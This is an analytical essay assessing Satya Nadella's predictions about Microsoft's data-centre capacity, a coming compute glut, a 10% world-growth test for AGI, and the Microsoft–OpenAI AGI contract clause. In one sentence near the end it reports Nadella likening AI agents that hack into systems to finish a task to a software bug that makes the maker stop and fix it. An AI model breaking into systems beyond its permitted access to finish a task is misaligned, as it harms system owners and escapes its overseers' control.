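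Reports in early 2025 that Microsoft was abandoning data-centre leases seemed to contradict the Jevons post, in which Nadella had predicted unlimited demand. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, raised this in November 2025, when he and Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella for the latter's podcast. Dylan Patel said Microsoft had begun a big pause in data-centre expansion in the second half of 2024, and that Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had taken sites it gave up. SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028 and had since cut the estimate to about 9.5.

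Nadella did not deny the pause. He said each new generation of Nvidia chips needs different power and cooling, and he did not want four or five years of depreciation on a single generation. He wanted data centres in more countries, partly because European rules restrict where customers' data can go. He also did not want to be "a hoster for one company", meaning OpenAI, which he expected to build its own data centres eventually.

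These are sensible reasons for building differently, but they don't show that Microsoft built enough. By the time of the interview, it was renting capacity from smaller cloud firms such as Nebius and Lambda. When Thompson asked in June 2026 whether he had underinvested, Nadella said, "Not really," but he also said Microsoft was "supply-constrained" and was turning away AI start-ups that wanted to rent GPUs. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a month later, executives told Business Insider that compute was so scarce that Microsoft gave it to Copilot before Azure's customers.

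The evidence so far supports the critics. Other companies wanted the sites, and Microsoft has had more customers than it can serve. But SemiAnalysis's estimated gap of about three gigawatts is for 2028. If capacity is cheap by then, Nadella will have been wise to wait and rent it.

### The forecast of overbuilding

Nadella told Patel in February 2025 that "there will be overbuild". He said companies and governments had all heard that AI needed more energy and compute, and everyone would race to supply it. He was "thrilled" that he would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because with so much construction "the prices are going to come down".

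This is compatible with Nadella's belief in growing demand. Britain's railway builders in the 1840s were right that people would travel by train, but many of their investors still lost money. A glut would help to test the Jevons argument, since it would lower the price of computing without making the models smarter.

Nadella has since become less definite. On BG2 that November, Gerstner asked Nadella whether he agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no chance of a glut in the next two to three years. He replied that nobody could really predict cycles of supply and demand. In July 2026 Nadella told investors that everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, the year a railway boom ended in a financial panic, and that there would be "ups and downs". Hood added that Microsoft could protect itself by buying fewer chips, which make up most of its spending and arrive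 fairly quickly.

So far, prices have moved in the opposite direction from the forecast. On the same call, Hood mentioned higher component prices and cited prices in the spot market, where buyers pay the current rate, as a sign of the shortage. But Nadella's forecast was for 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to judge.

For the forecast to come true, the rent for a given amount of computing would have to fall faster than it normally does as chips age. Some data centres would also have to stand partly empty, or their owners would have to write down their value. If providers are still turning customers away at the end of 2028 and rents have held up, the forecast will have been wrong. Microsoft already leases heavily because capacity is scarce, so its leasing alone will not show whether the forecast was right. The price it pays will be the useful evidence. Under the new accounting rule, many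 of those leases will not appear in its capital expenditure.

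## AGI and the 10% growth test

Nadella has mostly avoided predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive work a person can. In February 2025 he proposed judging AI by economic growth instead. Patel had told him that Microsoft's AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, would grow tenfold in about four years at its current rate, and asked what the company would do with so much machine intelligence. Nadella answered that the first thing to look for was growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. If people compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, he said, "let's have that Industrial Revolution type of growth."

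### Two thresholds and no date

Nadella listed his figures quickly: "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%." He then settled on "the world growing at 10%" as the real benchmark, and dismissed AI companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His remarks contain two thresholds, about 5% real growth in rich countries and 10% for the world, but he did not explain the 7%.

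Nadella also mistakenly suggested that growth in the developed world, which he put at 2%, was zero after inflation. The 2% that economists usually quote already excludes inflation, so rich economies were still growing, though slowly.

World growth of 10% is a much higher threshold than rich-country growth of 5%. Rich countries produce about 60% of the world's output at market exchange rates, so if they grew at 5%, all other countries together would have to grow at about 17.5% for the world to reach 10%.

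| Real growth per year | Years for output to double | A $100 trillion economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | $134 trillion |
| 5% | 14 | $163 trillion |
| 7% | 10 | $197 trillion |
| 10% | 7 | $259 trillion |

Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion in a year. Ordinary growth would supply about $3 trillion of that. AI would have to supply the other $7 trillion, and more each year after that.

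Patel says in his introduction to the interview that Nadella believes in 10% growth, but in this passage Nadella said only what would count as success. He came closest to a forecast later, when Patel imagined Microsoft growing as large as the world economy and Nadella joked that the world would be growing at 10%, "so we'll be fine". The 10% test is a benchmark with no date, so it can't be scored as a forecast, and slow growth in 2026 does not prove him wrong.

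### Where growth stands

Growth is far below both thresholds. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.2% for that year and 3.1% for 2026, with advanced economies at about 1.6%. In the United States, output per hour worked has risen by an average of about 2% a year since the Second World War. If total working hours grew by 0.5% a year, output per hour would have to rise by about 4.5% a year for the economy to grow at 5%.

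Even a rise in growth might be weak evidence that AI is useful, because building data centres adds to GDP before anyone does productive work with them. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP rises by about $4 billion. Any gain in productivity comes later, when customers use the machines to produce more.

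The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4% of the economy. He cautioned that other industries would probably have grown more without the boom. Growth driven by this investment would not be enough to meet Nadella's test, because he had told Patel, "It can't just be supply-side."

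Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely, but the well-known ones fall far short of his thresholds. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise world output by 7% over ten years, which would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over a decade. Both estimates predate capable agents, and Acemoglu's assumed that AI could profitably take over only a small share of tasks. They may well be too low, but even several times Goldman's figure would leave world growth below 10%.

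Nadella told Patel that he used a quicker gauge for Microsoft itself, the revenue from running AI models, because it shows whether customers find a use for the capacity. But he also said that the big winners should be "the broader industry" that uses AI, and much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from another AI company, OpenAI. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in fiscal 2026, perhaps 70% of its AI revenue, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The share is rough because Microsoft publishes no annual total for AI and the payments include a cut of OpenAI's sales.

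### GDP as a measure of AI

A company can train a model to do well on a test, or choose the test on which its model does best, but it cannot do either with world economic growth. A single country's growth can be misleading. Ireland's GDP rose by about 25% in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved assets there on paper. Most such transfers cancel out in the world total. Growth also depends on everyday use of AI, which a one-time demonstration may not reflect.

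But high growth can have other causes. Advanced economies grew by more than 5% in 2021 as they recovered from the pandemic, so they passed Nadella's lower threshold before ChatGPT existed. China grew at close to 10% a year for three decades, largely by adopting methods and machines that richer countries already had. A usable version of the test would require several years of high growth and some evidence that AI caused it.

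GDP also misses some gains. If a student gets free help from a chatbot instead of paying a tutor $50, measured output may fall by $50 even though the student learns just as much.

The test's more serious weakness is that a technology can take decades to raise growth. Electric power reached American factories in the 1880s, but manufacturers gained most from it in the 1920s, after they replaced the central steam engine with a motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor. Robert Solow, an economist who studied growth, said in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Nadella expects a similar delay in offices while firms reorganise their work.

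He also expects the law to slow AI down. He told Patel that nobody can deploy a powerful AI today unless a person accepts liability for it, and that "no society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that.'" He called the legal system perhaps the biggest limit on AI's power. If he is right, AI could become extremely capable years before growth rises much.

In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof barely affects GDP because it has no market price, and the computing and salaries that went into it are tiny beside a $100 trillion economy. It may eventually lead to valuable products, but probably not soon.

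Someone who watched only growth would therefore have missed one of the largest advances in AI so far. That is a good reason not to use Nadella's test to measure capability or warn of danger. Nadella himself does not seem to rely on growth figures for safety. On the All-In podcast in September 2026, he compared agents that hack into systems to finish a task to a database that loses customers' data, where the maker has to stop and fix the bug. He also wanted continuous monitoring of agents and independent testing, according to *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site ifeng.

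### Whether 10% growth needs AGI

Patel doubted that Nadella could set AGI aside and still hope for 10% growth. He said that tens of trillions of dollars in new value is close to the world's total wages, which he put at around $60 trillion. To produce that much, AI would have to automate or augment labour on a huge scale, which is more or less what people mean by AGI.

Nadella replied that cognitive work is not a fixed quantity. An agent may sort his email, he said, but then he has three important drafts to review. Patel asked whether AI would eventually review the drafts too. Nadella said it might, but by then there would be "a third thing" for people to do. Patel brought up horses, which can still do some things that cars can't but have mostly been replaced. Nadella thought the comparison was too narrow. He said people had valued what we now call cognitive labour for only about 200 years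 and could come to value other things, such as the help of a physical therapist.

This is a reply to the fear that people will have nothing to do. It doesn't answer Patel's point about growth, and may even strengthen it. Suppose AI takes over half of all work at almost no cost, and the people who did that work move to the other half. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can double, because twice as many people now do the part that AI can't. At 10% growth a year, the doubling takes about seven years. After that, growth slows again unless AI takes over more of the work. To sustain 10% growth for 24 years this way, AI would have to take over 90% of the original work.

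The real economy is more flexible than this example, since AI could also make people faster at the jobs they keep, and scientific discoveries could raise output everywhere. But the example shows why a few years of very high growth might not require AGI, while several decades of it probably would require something close. If Nadella's "third thing" always needs a person, the supply of people will eventually limit growth. Growth can continue if AI learns the third thing as quickly as it appears, but then his reassurance about work would be wrong. Nadella did not say how long 10% growth would have to last.

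### Microsoft's stake in who declares AGI

Nadella also had a commercial reason to dislike AGI announcements. For years, under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that would be hard to apply in a contract dispute.

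The companies later agreed on a definition that was easier to measure. According to Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Like Nadella's test, this definition uses money, but its threshold is far lower. The world would need about 70 times as much in extra output to grow at 10% for one year.

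When Nadella called self-declared AGI "nonsensical" in February 2025, Microsoft stood to lose from such a declaration by OpenAI. The two companies revised their contract that October. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. But its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end when the panel verified AGI, as would Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and held a stake of roughly 27% in the company, worth about $135 billion.

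In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of what remained of the AGI clause. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can now license the technology to others and sell its products through any cloud. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI or the research rights, so declaring AGI might still affect those rights, but it would no longer stop the revenue payments.

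Nadella repeated the growth test three months after the April 2026 change, when he had little reason to use it to protect the contract. This is some evidence that he had not proposed it only for that purpose.

### From "nonsensical" to "AGI-pilled"

On CNN on 26 July 2026, Fareed Zakaria asked Nadella whether AI was in a bubble. Nadella said that AI would drive productivity, and that this had to become growth across the whole economy. Otherwise, Stanciuc quoted him as saying, "we're not going to have this movie end well." The warning cannot be scored because he gave no percentage this time and did not say what a bad ending would be. His forecast that AI would drive productivity is undated and not yet due.

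Nadella had been just as doubtful about the word AGI. In October 2025 he said that he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the term had become "nonsensical", according to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), a summary of an interview on the technology show TBPN. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, he described AI as possibly the biggest change since the Industrial Revolution but still in its early days, and preferred to think of it as a tool that amplifies human thinking. He also warned of a "winner's curse", in which one company builds the best model but others make the money from it. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's Curse"* summed up his view as the value going to the platform, which is what Microsoft sells.

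The Effective Altruism Forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* took his polite answers to mean that he did not expect AGI any time soon. That is a plausible reading of his tone, but he did not say how capable AI would become, or by when. He rejected the usual definitions of AGI and said that people would find new work.

In 2026 Nadella talked more about who would benefit from AI. In June he compared the AI transition to the early years of globalisation and warned that dominant AI systems could "hollow out entire industries" (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a similar warning about a few firms "eating up the economy". In September he said superintelligence must help humanity and stay under human control (Compton,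 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). Later that month he called the industry "way too self-obsessed" and said people wanted to see the benefits of AI (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*).

In November 2026, at a discussion with reporters after his keynote at Microsoft's Ignite conference, Nadella said, "I am AGI-pilled". The slang usually describes someone who has become convinced that AGI is coming and will change nearly everything. Nadella said he meant it "at an economy level", where the question was how to organise the political economy around AGI. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reprints a long extract from The Verge's report. In that extract, he gives no date for AGI and does not say that it has arrived. He also said that he didn't think current models were conscious, and that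 the most important issue was how an economy could spread the technology widely.

Much of this repeats Nadella's earlier view. In February 2025 he told Patel that a stable democracy could not have "a return on capital and no return on labor". In November 2026 he said nobody could win an election in a democracy "if there's only capital and there's no labor".

His view of concentration in AI has changed more. In 2025 he said "I just don't see it" about a single model becoming dominant. He argued that business customers want several suppliers and that open-source models would constrain closed ones. By November 2026 he was saying that "the model has no limits" and could become a healthcare company, a financial company or anything else, and could take over the government. If there were only one firm, he said, "then it's over". He was describing a danger, not predicting it, but he now took seriously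 a possibility he had dismissed 21 months earlier.

When a reporter asked about Anthropic's new office products, Nadella warned that everyone might end up as "some affiliate of Anthropic". Microsoft sells models from several companies, so his warning about relying on one model is also an argument for buying from Microsoft.

Nadella had also raised the idea of AI without limits in his 2017 book, where he wrote that people might be "birthing a new species, one whose intelligence may have no upper limits". When Patel read him the passage in 2025, he talked about trust and the law instead of defending it. "AGI-pilled" is therefore mostly a new label for the same economic view, though he has changed how seriously he takes the risk of monopoly. Constantin reported that Nadella argued in his December 2026 essay that AI was already capable enough for much office work. He still thinks the hard part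 is getting the economy to use it.
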